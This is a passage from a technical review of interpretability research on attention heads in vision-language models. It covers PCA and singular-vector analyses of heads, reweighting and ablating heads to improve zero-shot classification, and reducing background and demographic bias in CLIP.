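For example, suppose one set has components (1, 0) and (0, 1), another has (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), and both have weights 3 and 1. The cosine between the two leading components is 0.8, and so is the cosine between the two second components. The values of $s_r$ are therefore 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and the score is $\sqrt{(51.84 + 0.64)/82} = 0.8$. But both sets span the same plane, so their principal angles are zero.

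The edit determines which comparison is more relevant. Removing both components has the same effect whichever set they came from, but halving the leading component and leaving the other alone gives different results for the two sets. Reweighting usually treats components individually, so the stricter comparison makes sense here.

A more serious problem is that the formula uses the highest *signed* cosine, although the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If we flip both signs in the second set, it becomes (−0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). The best match, at 0.6, is now between the leading component of one set and the minor component of the other, and the score falls from 0.8 to 0.28. In the worst case, (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0 against (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which are the same components with their signs flipped. Matching on the absolute value of the cosine would solve this, but Maiorca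 keeps the signed version.

Sign differences between components probably did not affect the published results much. If the signs had been random, many heads would have scored badly even when their components were the same, but the early heads came out nearly identical across datasets. The program may take absolute values, or the PCA software may choose signs by a fixed rule, which would usually give two nearly identical components the same sign.

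The score also lacks a natural baseline. Two unrelated sets of components will usually score above 0, because the procedure picks the best matches. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces* (2026) addresses this problem for a different comparison, between the weight matrices of different heads in GPT-2 Small. It measures similarity with the projection kernel, which is based on principal angles, and compares the results with those for random subspaces. The standard projection kernel sums the squared cosines of the principal angles, so for the two planes above it would be 2, the highest possible value, regardless of the signs.

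### What stays the same across datasets

Basile and colleagues compared 13 image collections with ImageNet, their reference. These included small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), textures (DTD), cars, scenes (SUN397), satellite images (EuroSAT), traffic signs (GTSRB), house numbers (SVHN) and handwritten digits (MNIST). One collection was a control of 10,000 images of random pixels.

In OpenCLIP, the heads in the first layers had almost the same components on nearly every dataset. Maiorca attributes this to early layers extracting simple visual patterns that occur in most pictures. The components became less similar across datasets with depth, and in the last layers only a few heads per dataset stood out.

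The datasets most similar to ImageNet either shared classes with it or contained fairly general images. They included SUN397, DTD, the cars dataset, and ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings of the ImageNet classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain the same kind of picture, had almost identical patterns of similarity across the heads. The datasets that resembled ImageNet were largely the same in the other models. When Basile and colleagues averaged each dataset's scores over all heads, the averages had a mean correlation of 0.97 between models. But these averages cover hundreds of heads, so they don't show whether individual heads in different models do the same job.

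Basile and colleagues then used simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit to describe some of the late heads that stood out in OpenCLIP.

| Head | Description | Comparison with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 7 | Seasons | Stands out on datasets with scenery, such as SUN397, GTSRB and above all EuroSAT |
| Layer 22, head 11 | Shades of grey | Extremely different on ImageNet-Sketch |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Numbers | Stands out on MNIST and SVHN |

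The grey head varies differently on ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet, although ImageNet-Sketch is otherwise among the datasets most similar to ImageNet. This makes sense because the drawings show the same objects but in greyscale. Head 1 of layer 23 also stood out on both MNIST and SVHN, but it stood out on random pixels too, so it can't be specific to digits.

The score does not depend on the overall size of a head's activations, so it cannot show that the season and number heads are "highly activated" on these datasets, as Maiorca describes them. If every activation on MNIST were ten times larger, the weights for MNIST would be too, and the factor would cancel between the score's numerator and denominator, so a head could barely respond to a dataset and still get a high score.

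The similarity score would fall with depth even if the first component were equally stable everywhere, because the score also depends on how much of the variance that component explains. If both datasets have the same spread of variance, each component counts in proportion to the *square* of its share. If only the first component matched and the others had nothing in common, an early head whose first component explains 50% of the variance, with ten others at 5% each, would score $\sqrt{0.25/0.275}$, or 0.95. A late head whose first component explains 10%, with eighteen others at 5% each, would score $\sqrt{0.01/0.055}$, or 0.43.

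PCA also cannot reliably separate components that explain similar amounts of variance. If two components have equal variance, any rotation of them within their plane fits the data equally well, so a slightly different sample of images can produce different components. Late heads are more susceptible because their variance is spread more evenly. Comparing two random halves of ImageNet would show how much of the drop in stability comes from sampling rather than real differences between datasets.

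This affects how widely a single set of components can be reused. Basile and colleagues compute their components once on ImageNet and use them for ten classification tasks. The early heads support that choice because their components are nearly identical across datasets, though a high similarity score there mostly reflects the first component. In the late layers, where most of the recognisable specialisation appears, an ImageNet component may mix several directions that matter separately for traffic signs or digits. Reweighting it can still be useful, since the ImageNet components remain a valid set of axes for the head's output, but its label may not apply to the new dataset.

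### Finding directions in the weights instead

Another option is to skip the images and decompose the head's weights. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, do this for OpenCLIP. The value matrix $W_V$, which a head applies to each token's vector, and its output matrix $W_O$ act together as a single matrix, which has its own singular value decomposition:

$$W_{VO} = W_V W_O = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

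Each $u_i$ is a direction the head reads from the residual stream, $v_i$ is the direction it writes in response, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the connection. In OpenCLIP's ViT-Large, every head has 64 such pairs.

These directions are related to the principal components of the head's output. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the head's input after it has averaged over tokens. The covariance of the output is then

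$$V \Sigma\, (U^\top C\, U)\, \Sigma V^\top$$

If the input varied equally and independently along all the directions that the head reads, $U^\top C\, U$ would be a multiple of the identity matrix. The principal components would then be exactly the vectors $v_i$, in the same order. Real inputs vary unequally, so the principal components differ from the $v_i$. The weights determine what a head can write, but the principal components also depend on the inputs it usually receives. For example, a head might have a strong connection for snow that hardly shows in its output on a dataset of indoor scenes.

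Gentile and colleagues describe each $v_i$ as a combination of concepts from ConceptNet, a public network of everyday terms. The simplest method, choosing the terms most similar to the vector, gives coherent lists but captures only a narrow part of the vector. Non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit, which allows only positive coefficients, reconstructs the vector much better, but often from largely unrelated terms. Their own algorithm, COMP, also chooses terms that match the part of the vector not yet accounted for, but favours those similar to terms already chosen.

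For the strongest direction in head 7 of layer 22, COMP returned the phrases "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter", "winter buds" and "winter in valley". Basile and colleagues had already identified this head as the season head from its activations. The two descriptions aren't fully independent, because both rely on CLIP's text vectors. But COMP used no photographs, so the link with seasons is unlikely to be just an accident of the pictures in ImageNet.

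Gentile and colleagues tested the descriptions more widely on the last four layers. A language model rated the coherence of each list of concepts, and COMP balanced coherence and accurate reconstruction well. Some vectors could not be reconstructed accurately even with fifty concepts, perhaps because they partly encode something that has no name. Yet replacing all the singular vectors in the last layer with their reconstructions barely changed classification accuracy on several datasets.

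That result is reassuring about what the reconstructions preserve, but less so about the labels. A large dictionary can approximate almost any direction fairly closely, and the reconstruction can work well even if the chosen words describe the direction poorly. Gentile and colleagues tested the labels more directly. They searched 12 million captioned images for those most similar to each vector, and a vision-language model judged whether the images fitted the list of concepts. The ratings were consistently high, especially in the last layer, and TextSpan's descriptions of whole heads were too coarse to capture everything the heads do.

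The signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ are arbitrary, since flipping both leaves the weight matrix unchanged. But a combination with only positive coefficients describes just one end of $v_i$, so the sign determines which end gets the label. If "winter" describes one end, the other might be summer, or nothing in particular. Rescaling $\sigma_i$ changes the output at both ends.

### Whether further training changes the directions

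Singular vectors of the weights do not depend on a dataset, but further training could still change them. Gentile and colleagues trained CLIP further on pictures of flowers, pets or birds, and compared each head's $v_i$ before and after using normalised spectral cosine similarity. The vectors stayed very similar, both when training updated all the weights and when it used LoRA, which takes less compute and learns a small correction to the weights.

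They also decomposed the change in each weight matrix (the new matrix minus the old one). Most of the resulting directions had descriptions that fitted the training data, such as "alpine flowers" for the flower model, "english bulldog" for the pet model and "black catbird" for the bird model.

Gentile and colleagues conclude that further training mainly reweights a stable set of directions. If so, reweighting alone might give similar results. But the similarity score supports only the claim that the directions are stable. If the vectors stay the same, the score is 1 however much the singular values change, as long as they keep their order. Stable vectors are also unsurprising when training changes the weights only slightly.

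### Why singular vectors might line up with meaningful features

The definition of a singular vector does not guarantee that it corresponds to anything meaningful. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) partly explains why it might, although for a different part of the head, the matrix $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$, which determines how much attention one token pays to another. The singular vectors of $\Omega$ describe what a head attends to, while those of $W_{VO}$ describe what it passes on.

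They first trained a small artificial model in which every token was a sum of known features, with 20 features fitted into 10 dimensions. Its one attention head had to attend from tokens containing one particular feature to tokens containing another. After training, $\Omega$ had one large singular value, whose two singular vectors lined up with these two features. In a larger model with 100 features and 20 such pairs, every pair had its own singular vectors.

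They also prove a general result for a head that should respond to a single pair of features, $x_1$ and $y_1$. After training, the singular vectors satisfy

$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1$$

where $\Sigma_X = XX^\top$ for a matrix $X$ whose columns are all the features that can occur in the attending token, and $\Sigma_Y$ is the equivalent for the tokens it attends to. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $\Sigma_X$ is a multiple of the identity and the alignment is exact. Otherwise, the singular vector tilts away from directions where features are crowded. For example, if $\Sigma_X$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and $x_1$ points along (1, 1), then $u_1$ points along (0.25, 1), and the cosine between them is 0.86. When Franco and colleagues made the features in their artificial model about as uneven as they estimate those of GPT-2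 to be, the average cosine stayed above 0.75.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so they tested a consequence of the theory instead. The score that a head gives to a pair of tokens $r$ and $s$, before normalisation, splits into one term per singular vector:

$$r^\top \Omega\, s = \sum_k (r \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot s)$$

A few terms should dominate the sum if singular vectors line up with features and a pair of tokens contains only a few features that the head responds to. Franco and colleagues looked for this in two small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

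In the Pythia heads known to take part in this task, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to account for the attention that a token received relative to the others. This count is somewhat lenient because the terms can be negative, so one large term can exceed a total that many smaller terms reduce. But a separate measure of how concentrated the terms are supported this finding. The concentration developed during training, and it disappeared when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values unchanged. A few large singular values therefore can't explain the result, which depends on the directions of the singular vectors.

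The largest terms often came from the *smallest* singular values. If the same is true of what heads write to the residual stream, keeping only the strongest directions, as people often do to reduce the number of weights, could discard some of the directions that matter most for a task.

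## Reweighting attention-head components to improve image classification

Basile and colleagues used their analysis of attention heads to develop ResiDual, an edit meant to make image classification more accurate. It learns one weight for each principal component of every head and feed-forward layer. They tested it on CLIP, OpenCLIP and BLIP, which can sort images into classes they weren't trained to recognise.

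### Matching an image to descriptions

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a truck". Its text encoder turns each description into a vector $t_c$, and its image encoder turns the image into a vector $Y$. CLIP predicts the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with $Y$. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it needs no labelled images from the task.

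$Y$ is a sum of contributions $U_i$ from the heads, the feed-forward layers and the embedding, so the comparison with a class splits in the same way:

$$Y \cdot t_c = \sum_i U_i \cdot t_c$$

Every attention head contributes to the score of every class, even if it encodes nothing relevant. When OpenCLIP classifies a handwritten digit, its season head still contributes to the scores for "three" and "eight". Basile and colleagues suspected that such contributions obscure the useful ones.

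The edits change only the terms of this sum. The network runs as usual, and no layer receives altered input, because the edits apply only when the contributions are added up at the end.

### Keeping 5% of the heads

The first edit is coarse. It keeps the best 5% of the heads, about 19 of OpenCLIP's 384, and sets everything else to zero, including all the feed-forward layers. Basile and colleagues tried three ways to rank the heads:

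- by how strongly a head's output correlates with the model's full output;
- by the same correlation, computed only within the span of the class descriptions;
- by how accurately the head classifies labelled images on its own.

They compared these with random sets of heads, averaged over ten draws, and with a version that keeps all the heads and nothing else. Finally, they used labelled images to learn one weight per head by gradient descent. The table gives accuracies for OpenCLIP's ViT-Large model. The average for seven of the ten datasets was calculated from the published figures.

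| Version | MNIST | SVHN | EuroSAT | Average of other seven | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| All heads, nothing else | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Top 5%, correlation with output | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Top 5%, correlation within class span | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Top 5%, accuracy on labelled images | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
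| Random 5% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| One learned weight per head | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The 19 selected heads can perform about as well as the whole model, but the improvement in the average comes almost entirely from the two digit datasets, MNIST and SVHN. On the seven datasets in the fifth column, all three selections did slightly worse than the unmodified model. Basile and colleagues also tested selection on BLIP, where the three rankings averaged 0.58, 0.60 and 0.61, against 0.59 for the unmodified model. So a few heads hold most of what the model needs for these tasks, but discarding the others does not reliably improve it.

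The random control is also weaker than it looks. Most of the recognisable specialisation appears in the last four layers, which contain only a sixth of the heads, so a random set of 19 heads includes only about three from these layers. A fairer control would draw random heads from the same layers as the selected ones. The good result for the first ranking is also less surprising because heads that correlate with the full output should produce similar predictions.

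Learning the weights helped far more than selection. Learning one weight per head raised average accuracy from 0.70 to 0.84, and accuracy on MNIST from 0.54 to 0.97. Maiorca concludes that the heads' contributions already contain the information needed for these tasks, but that it is obscured when they are summed. The result supports this, since the weights can only rescale those contributions.

### One weight per component

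ResiDual uses the reweighting formula from the first section to give each principal component of a head its own weight, rather than scaling the whole head by a single weight. The components and means come from ImageNet and stay fixed, as do the text vectors. Training on labelled images from the task changes only the weights $\lambda$.

If $\phi_{ik}$ is component $k$ of unit $i$, and $z_{ik}$ is the image's coordinate along it, the comparison with a class becomes

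$$\hat{Y} \cdot t_c = \sum_i \sum_k \lambda_{ik}\, z_{ik}\, (\phi_{ik} \cdot t_c)$$

Each term multiplies how far the image lies along a component by how strongly that component points towards the class. Suppose an image has a coordinate of 2 along a component whose dot product is 0.03 with "eight" and −0.02 with "one". The component adds 0.06 to the score for "eight" and subtracts 0.04 from the score for "one". A weight of 3 triples these contributions to 0.18 and −0.12. The cosine also divides by the length of $\hat{Y}$, but that is the same for every class and doesn't affect which class scores highest.

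OpenCLIP has 384 attention heads with 64 components each (24,576 in total) and 24 feed-forward layers with 768 each (18,432 in total). Together these make up the 43,000 weights that Basile and colleagues report. The embedding adds none, presumably because the model reads the image vector from an extra token whose embedding is the same for every image and so has no variance.

Training runs for at most 30 passes through the data and stops early if validation accuracy does not improve for five passes. An automatic procedure chooses the learning rate.

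Basile and colleagues also tested two smaller versions. One has 13,200 weights and uses only the attention heads, keeping enough components to explain 90% of each head's variance. The other reweights the 768 principal components of the final output, without separating it into units.

### Comparison with a linear map

ResiDual learns from labelled images, so the edited classifier is no longer zero-shot. Maiorca summarises the method as working "with no fine-tuning", which is true of the network's own weights. Because ResiDual uses labels, the fair comparison is with another method that uses the same labels, not with the unmodified model. Basile and colleagues trained a linear map that multiplies the final image vector by a learned matrix before comparing it with the text vectors.

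| Version | Learned weights (OpenCLIP) | BLIP | CLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 590,000 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| ResiDual, all components | 43,000 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| ResiDual, heads and 90% of variance | 13,200 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| ResiDual, final output only | 768 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

ResiDual matches or slightly beats the linear map on average, with far fewer learned weights. On most datasets, both methods came close to the results of fine-tuning the whole image encoder for each task, again with the text vectors fixed, which was used as an upper limit. Most of the improvement over the unmodified model therefore comes from having labelled data, and a standard method can achieve it too.

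The 768 output weights average 0.84 on OpenCLIP, the same as the 384 head weights in the earlier experiment. They do worse on SVHN, at 0.64 against 0.70, which suggests that separating the heads matters more there than having more weights.

The difference in size is real, but the linear map makes it look larger than it needs to be. Applying a matrix $A$ and an offset $b$ to the image vector gives each class the score

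$$(AY + b) \cdot t_c = Y \cdot (A^\top t_c) + b \cdot t_c$$

With ten classes whose text vectors are linearly independent, $A$ can turn them into any ten vectors. The map is then equivalent to an ordinary linear classifier, which needs 768 weights and one offset per class, or 7,690 parameters for the ten digits. That is fewer than the 13,200 weights in the smaller version of ResiDual. For tasks with more than 17 classes, this version of ResiDual needs fewer parameters than the classifier, which would need about 305,000 for the 397 scene classes in SUN397.

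The number of learned weights is also an incomplete measure of ResiDual's practical overhead, because the method needs the stored components and each head's separate contribution. An engineer cannot simply merge the weights into the model's matrices, because later layers still need the unedited outputs. But the components are the same for every task, so each new task adds only a small set of weights.

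### Why house numbers are different

ResiDual has a clear advantage over the linear map on SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. It scores 0.86 against 0.75 with OpenCLIP, and leads by 0.09 with CLIP and 0.16 with BLIP. On the other nine datasets, the two methods perform about equally. Both average 0.92 with OpenCLIP and 0.91 with CLIP, while with BLIP ResiDual averages 0.89 and the linear map 0.88.

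The linear map receives only the sum of the contributions, and adding them can destroy information. Suppose one head adds +1 along some direction for a "three" and −1 for an "eight", while another adds +3 or −3 along the same direction depending on the background. The possible sums are 4 and −2 for a "three", and 2 and −4 for an "eight". The sign of the sum is right only half the time, and rescaling the sum can't fix that. Giving the second head a weight of 0 makes the sign always right.

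Maiorca attributes the SVHN gap to the output lacking features the task needs. He cites as confirmation the output-only version of ResiDual, which scores 0.64 on SVHN with OpenCLIP, against 0.86 for the full version. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a similar gap appears on a task where the output does have the features. On traffic signs with BLIP, the output-only version scores 0.59 against 0.87 for the full version, yet the linear map also reaches 0.87. The output must therefore contain the features for traffic signs, even though rescaling its principal components can't make good use of them.

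The linear map's result is better evidence. With ten classes, the map is as flexible as any linear classifier, so 0.75 should be close to the best a linear method can do with OpenCLIP's output on SVHN. A nonlinear classifier might do better. But ResiDual is also linear in the contributions, and it does better because it acts on them before they merge.

### The missing mean

As noted in the first section, the printed formula subtracts each unit's mean and never adds it back. Maiorca's thesis corrects another detail by replacing an inverse matrix with a transpose, because the truncated set of components has no inverse, but it still doesn't add the mean back.

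Adding the mean vector $\mu$ to every image's representation changes the score of class $c$ by $\mu \cdot t_c$. This amount is the same for all images but differs between classes, so it biases the model toward some of them. Suppose that, for an image of a three, $\mu$ contributes 0.20 to the score for "three" and 0.25 to the score for "eight", and the rest of the representation contributes 0.04 and 0.01. The totals are 0.24 and 0.26, so the model picks "eight". Without $\mu$, it would correctly pick "three".

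Dropping the mean could therefore raise or lower accuracy before any weights are learned. Testing the model with the means subtracted and all the weights set to 1 would separate this effect from that of reweighting. The linear map can learn the same correction if it has an offset. Its reported size on BLIP suggests it does, since 65,800 weights is about the size of a 256-by-256 matrix plus 256 offsets. So the missing mean probably doesn't explain ResiDual's lead on SVHN, but it makes the gain over the unmodified model harder to interpret.

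The same problem affects the selection of heads. Setting 95% of them to zero also removes their average contributions, so part of the improvement on MNIST may come from removing an unhelpful bias toward certain digits. Mean ablation would keep these averages and show how much of the gain remains without that effect.

### What the weights cannot do

ResiDual can only rescale directions that a unit already uses. Maiorca acknowledges this basic limitation and expects the method to fail when no unit has components relevant to the task.

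To improve classification, a component must distinguish the classes and also point in a useful direction. If a component distinguishes two models of car perfectly but is perpendicular to the difference between their text vectors, it adds equally to both scores whatever its weight. A linear map can rotate the component towards the right description, which may be why it does slightly better than ResiDual on some tasks with many similar classes. On CLIP, the linear map reaches 0.89 for cars, against 0.86 for ResiDual, and 0.82 for scenes, against 0.80.

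Using ImageNet components for every task seems to do little harm to performance, even though the components of late heads differ between datasets. On OpenCLIP, ResiDual with ImageNet components reaches 0.99 on handwritten digits, 0.98 on satellite images and 0.92 on traffic signs, none of which look much like ImageNet photographs. The full set of components spans everything a head can output, so the choice of images only determines which directions get their own weights.

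Keeping 90% of the variance is riskier, because a direction with little variance on ImageNet might matter for digits. With BLIP, the smaller version's accuracy falls from 0.81 to 0.77 on SVHN and from 0.87 to 0.84 on traffic signs. But this version also drops the weights for the feed-forward layers, so we can't tell which change caused the loss.

The results don't show that principal components are the best directions to reweight. Any set of 64 perpendicular directions in a head would allow the same number of weights. Isolating the benefit of PCA would require training the same weights on randomly rotated components.

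The method needs only a fixed vector for each class, which does not have to come from text. Maiorca mentions class prototypes as an alternative to descriptions. A prototype can be the average vector of a class's labelled images, and using such prototypes would extend the edit to models trained without captions, such as DINOv2. The model would then depend on labelled images even before the edit, so the starting point would no longer be zero-shot.

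### Reweighting whole heads in models that write text

Basile, Maiorca and three colleagues returned to head selection with Head Pursuit, a method published in 2025 and also described in Maiorca's thesis. It works on models that generate text, including models that answer questions about images. These models choose each token by comparing their final vector with one vector per vocabulary entry. Head Pursuit takes the vectors for a list of keywords, such as colour words, and uses simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit to measure how much of each head's variance they explain. It then multiplies the whole output of the top heads by a single number.

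Unlike ResiDual, it makes this change while the model is running, so later layers also receive the altered output. It uses hand-set weights, usually −1 to suppress a concept or 5 to enhance it. A weight of −1 reverses what the head adds, which is more drastic than removing it.

The random control is also stricter. The experiments use ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set but none of the same heads. This fixes the main weakness of the control in the ResiDual experiments.

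Reversing the top 32 heads disrupted the performance of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that takes both images and text, on six image classification datasets. Reversing 32 random heads did much less harm or none. The results were similar with 16 heads, except on textures, where accuracy barely fell. The heads selected for MNIST overlapped substantially with those selected for SVHN, and reversing either set also made the model worse at recognising traffic signs, many of which contain numbers.

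These results are better evidence that particular heads matter for particular tasks than the original control was. They don't show that amplifying the same heads would improve classification, because the classification experiments only reversed them.

In the image captioning experiments, reversing as few as 16 heads almost completely removed words for colours, sentiments or quantities from LLaVA's captions, depending on which heads were chosen. CIDEr, a score based on similarity to captions written by people, stayed at or above 80% of its original value. Multiplying 32 heads by 5 increased the number of target words by more than 60% in all three cases. For colours, the effect grew smoothly as the multiplier rose from 2 to 8, and CIDEr fell by at most 12% for multipliers up to 5.

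Head Pursuit also reduced offensive text from Mistral-7B, a language model. Reversing 32 heads chosen with a list of toxic words cut the number of responses that a classifier labelled toxic by 34% on one set of prompts and 51% on another. Reversing random heads raised the number by 13% on the first set and lowered it by 5% on the second. Toxic words that were not used to choose the heads also became rarer, so the chosen heads affect more than the words on the list.

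## Removing background, demographic and caption bias from vision-language models

An image classifier can rely on cues unrelated to the object it should recognise. The vision-language model CLIP, for example, correctly classifies only about half of waterbirds when they appear on land. Researchers have tried to correct such errors by removing part of the model's internal activations. Some methods remove whole attention heads, while others remove a few directions from an image's vector.

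### The Waterbirds test

Shiori Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset in 2019 by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Each pairing of bird type and background forms a group, and the background is misleading in two of the four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it performs worst.

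Average accuracy can hide reliance on the background. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary classifier on the image vectors of a small CLIP model. Average accuracy rose from 72.1% to 78.5%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 49.7% to 35.2%. Only 240 of the 4,795 labelled images have a mismatched background, compared with half the test images, so a classifier can do well on the labelled images by learning to rely on the background.

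### Removing the components that encode location

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, removed parts of the network that encode where a photograph was taken. They described location with seven words: sea, beach, forest, desert, city, sky and marsh. They scored each attention head and feed-forward layer by how closely its contribution tracked the full image vector within the span of those words. They then mean-ablated the ten components most associated with location but not with the class "bird", using averages over Waterbirds.

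The table gives CLIP's accuracy in each group.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Waterbird on land | 50.7% | 74.6% |
| Landbird on water | 53.4% | 74.4% |
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| Average of the four groups | 72.7% | 79.0% |

Accuracy rose by more than 20 points where the background misleads and fell by 9 to 11 points where it helps. The average improves because it gives all four groups equal weight. If 95% of the photographs had matching backgrounds, with equal numbers of both kinds of bird, overall accuracy would, on these figures, fall from about 91% to 83%. Whether the edit helps therefore depends on how often the background misleads in use and how much the errors in those cases matter.

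The trade-off was milder in other models. Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested five image models that have no text encoder, after learning linear maps from each model's components into CLIP's space. Worst-group accuracy rose in all five. In DINO it rose from 80.0% to 91.1%, while the two matching groups lost 4 percentage points or less. DINOv2 had little room to improve and went from 96.7% to 97.8%.

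### Finding biased heads from the model's mistakes

This method requires someone to name the misleading cue in advance. Yeo and colleagues' method, Locate-Then-Correct, instead finds the heads from the images the model gets wrong. It uses only images with mismatched backgrounds.

1. For each image, measure how strongly each head's contribution favours the predicted class over the other class.
2. Record which head favours it most.
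3. Count how often each head comes first among the misclassified images, and subtract how often it comes first among the correctly classified ones.

A head that leads mainly in the mistakes probably encodes the background, since that is what points to the wrong class. A head that leads mainly in the correct predictions probably encodes the bird. (One step of the printed derivation measures support for the *correct* class instead. That would pick out the wrong heads among the mistakes, so it is probably a slip in notation.)

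The correction has two parts. It mean-ablates the background heads, although zero ablation worked equally well, and it strengthens the bird heads. For the second part, GPT-4o lists visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and CLIP's text encoder turns each difference into a direction $u$. The head's output $z$ becomes

$$z' = z + \frac{z \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\, u$$

This doubles the coordinate along $u$, so it is a reweighting with a weight of 2 and no mean subtraction. Yeo and colleagues call it "knowledge injection", though it only amplifies what the head already contains.

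The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for three sizes of OpenCLIP.

| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Ablate background heads | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Amplify bird heads | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

Amplification accounts for most of the improvement, especially in ViT-L/14, where the method selects only one background head and two bird heads. Average accuracy also rose in all three models, by 2.5 to 11.8 points.

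The random control shows that the choice of heads matters a lot. It may also make the selected heads look better than a neutral comparison would, because amplifying the wrong heads can do harm. One of the paper's example differences is "water background" against "land background". Doubling that direction in a head that encodes the background would strengthen the bias.

It is less clear that editing individual heads works better than editing the final vectors. According to the abstract, the gain is over 50% relative to other methods that need no training, but the lead over the best of them was 5.2, 1.3 and 10.6 points in the three models. Ablation without amplification can also work better than the table suggests. Balasubramanian and colleagues reached 74.4% on a ViT-B/16 CLIP model by ablating ten components. Their figure is only roughly comparable because they rebuilt the dataset to exclude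 backgrounds that already contained birds.

The benefit nearly disappeared on CounterAnimal, a set of natural photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings, such as a polar bear on snow or on grass. Yeo and colleagues used the background heads found on Waterbirds and raised accuracy on the unusual pictures by only 0.4, 0.2 and 1.1 points, though every competing method made the model worse.

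Yeo and colleagues also tested gender bias, using generated images of men and women in 177 occupations. For the ten occupations with the largest gaps, the average accuracy gap between images of men and women fell from 74.0 to 10.0 points in ViT-B/16, from 54.7 to 18.0 in ViT-L/14, and from 67.7 to 27.4 in ViT-H/14. Across all test occupations, the gap fell from 13–16 points to about 10.

Here the random control undermines much of the result. Editing random heads reduced the gap for the ten worst occupations to 30.5, 35.3 and 33.4 points, while ablating the selected heads without amplification left larger gaps of 43.9, 43.7 and 59.5. The ten occupations were the most extreme in the unedited model, so almost any change would probably bring them closer to the average. The gap can also shrink because the model gets worse at recognising the group it used to favour.

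### Where CLIP encodes gender and age

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) uses ablation to find where bias arises rather than to fix it. The experiments used a CLIP model with 384 attention heads and 25,416 photographs of people in 42 professions from the FACET dataset.

For each profession, they compared each head's average output with text vectors for the profession and for demographic descriptions, such as "female person" or "older person". They flagged a head if one demographic description stood out from the others and the head was also somewhat related to the profession. They measured bias with Cramér's $V$, which is 0 if men and women in the same profession get the same predictions and 1 if gender fully determines the prediction.

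The method flagged four heads for gender, all in layers 21 to 23, the last three layers that contained any flagged heads. Mean-ablating them lowered the average $V$ from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.30% to 64.72%. Mean-ablating ten random sets of heads from the same layers left $V$ at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

The thresholds for flagging heads came from a search that minimised $V$ on the same images, which favours the selected heads over the random ones. But the drop is more than nine times the standard deviation of the random sets, so the search alone is unlikely to explain it. The phrases TextSpan assigns to the most important of the four heads, such as "A photo of a woman", also support the selection.

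The overall reduction is small, but it is much larger for doctors. The table shows how the model classified 180 male and 179 female doctors.

| Prediction | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 37.2% | 38.3% | 13.4% | 29.6% |
| Nurse | 39.4% | 36.7% | 78.2% | 55.3% |

Head 4 in layer 23 accounts for most of this change. Ablating it alone raised the share of female doctors classified as doctors to 26.3%. But accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points, because the edit makes the model less likely to answer "nurse" in general. Yasser and colleagues warn against using ablation as a remedy, since it can shift bias from one group or profession to another.

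Age was harder to locate. Ablating three flagged heads lowered the average $V$ for age only from 0.224 to 0.222. The model recognised 89.3% of young guards but only 44.8% of older ones, and the edit didn't change the figure for older guards. Age information may be spread over more heads, or the text descriptions may be a poor way to find it. There were only 29 older guards, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

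### Removing coordinates or a subspace

Ablating a head removes everything it encodes, including information unrelated to gender. SFID makes a finer edit to the final image vector. It finds the 100 coordinates most useful for predicting an attribute and replaces them with neutral values. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, argue that this approach fails because information about the attribute is spread over directions that are not aligned with individual coordinates.

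Their main evidence comes from CLIP's vectors for FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by gender, race and age. After SFID replaced 100 of the 512 coordinates, a newly trained linear classifier still predicted gender with 94.0% accuracy, down from 94.7%. Results for race and age were similar.

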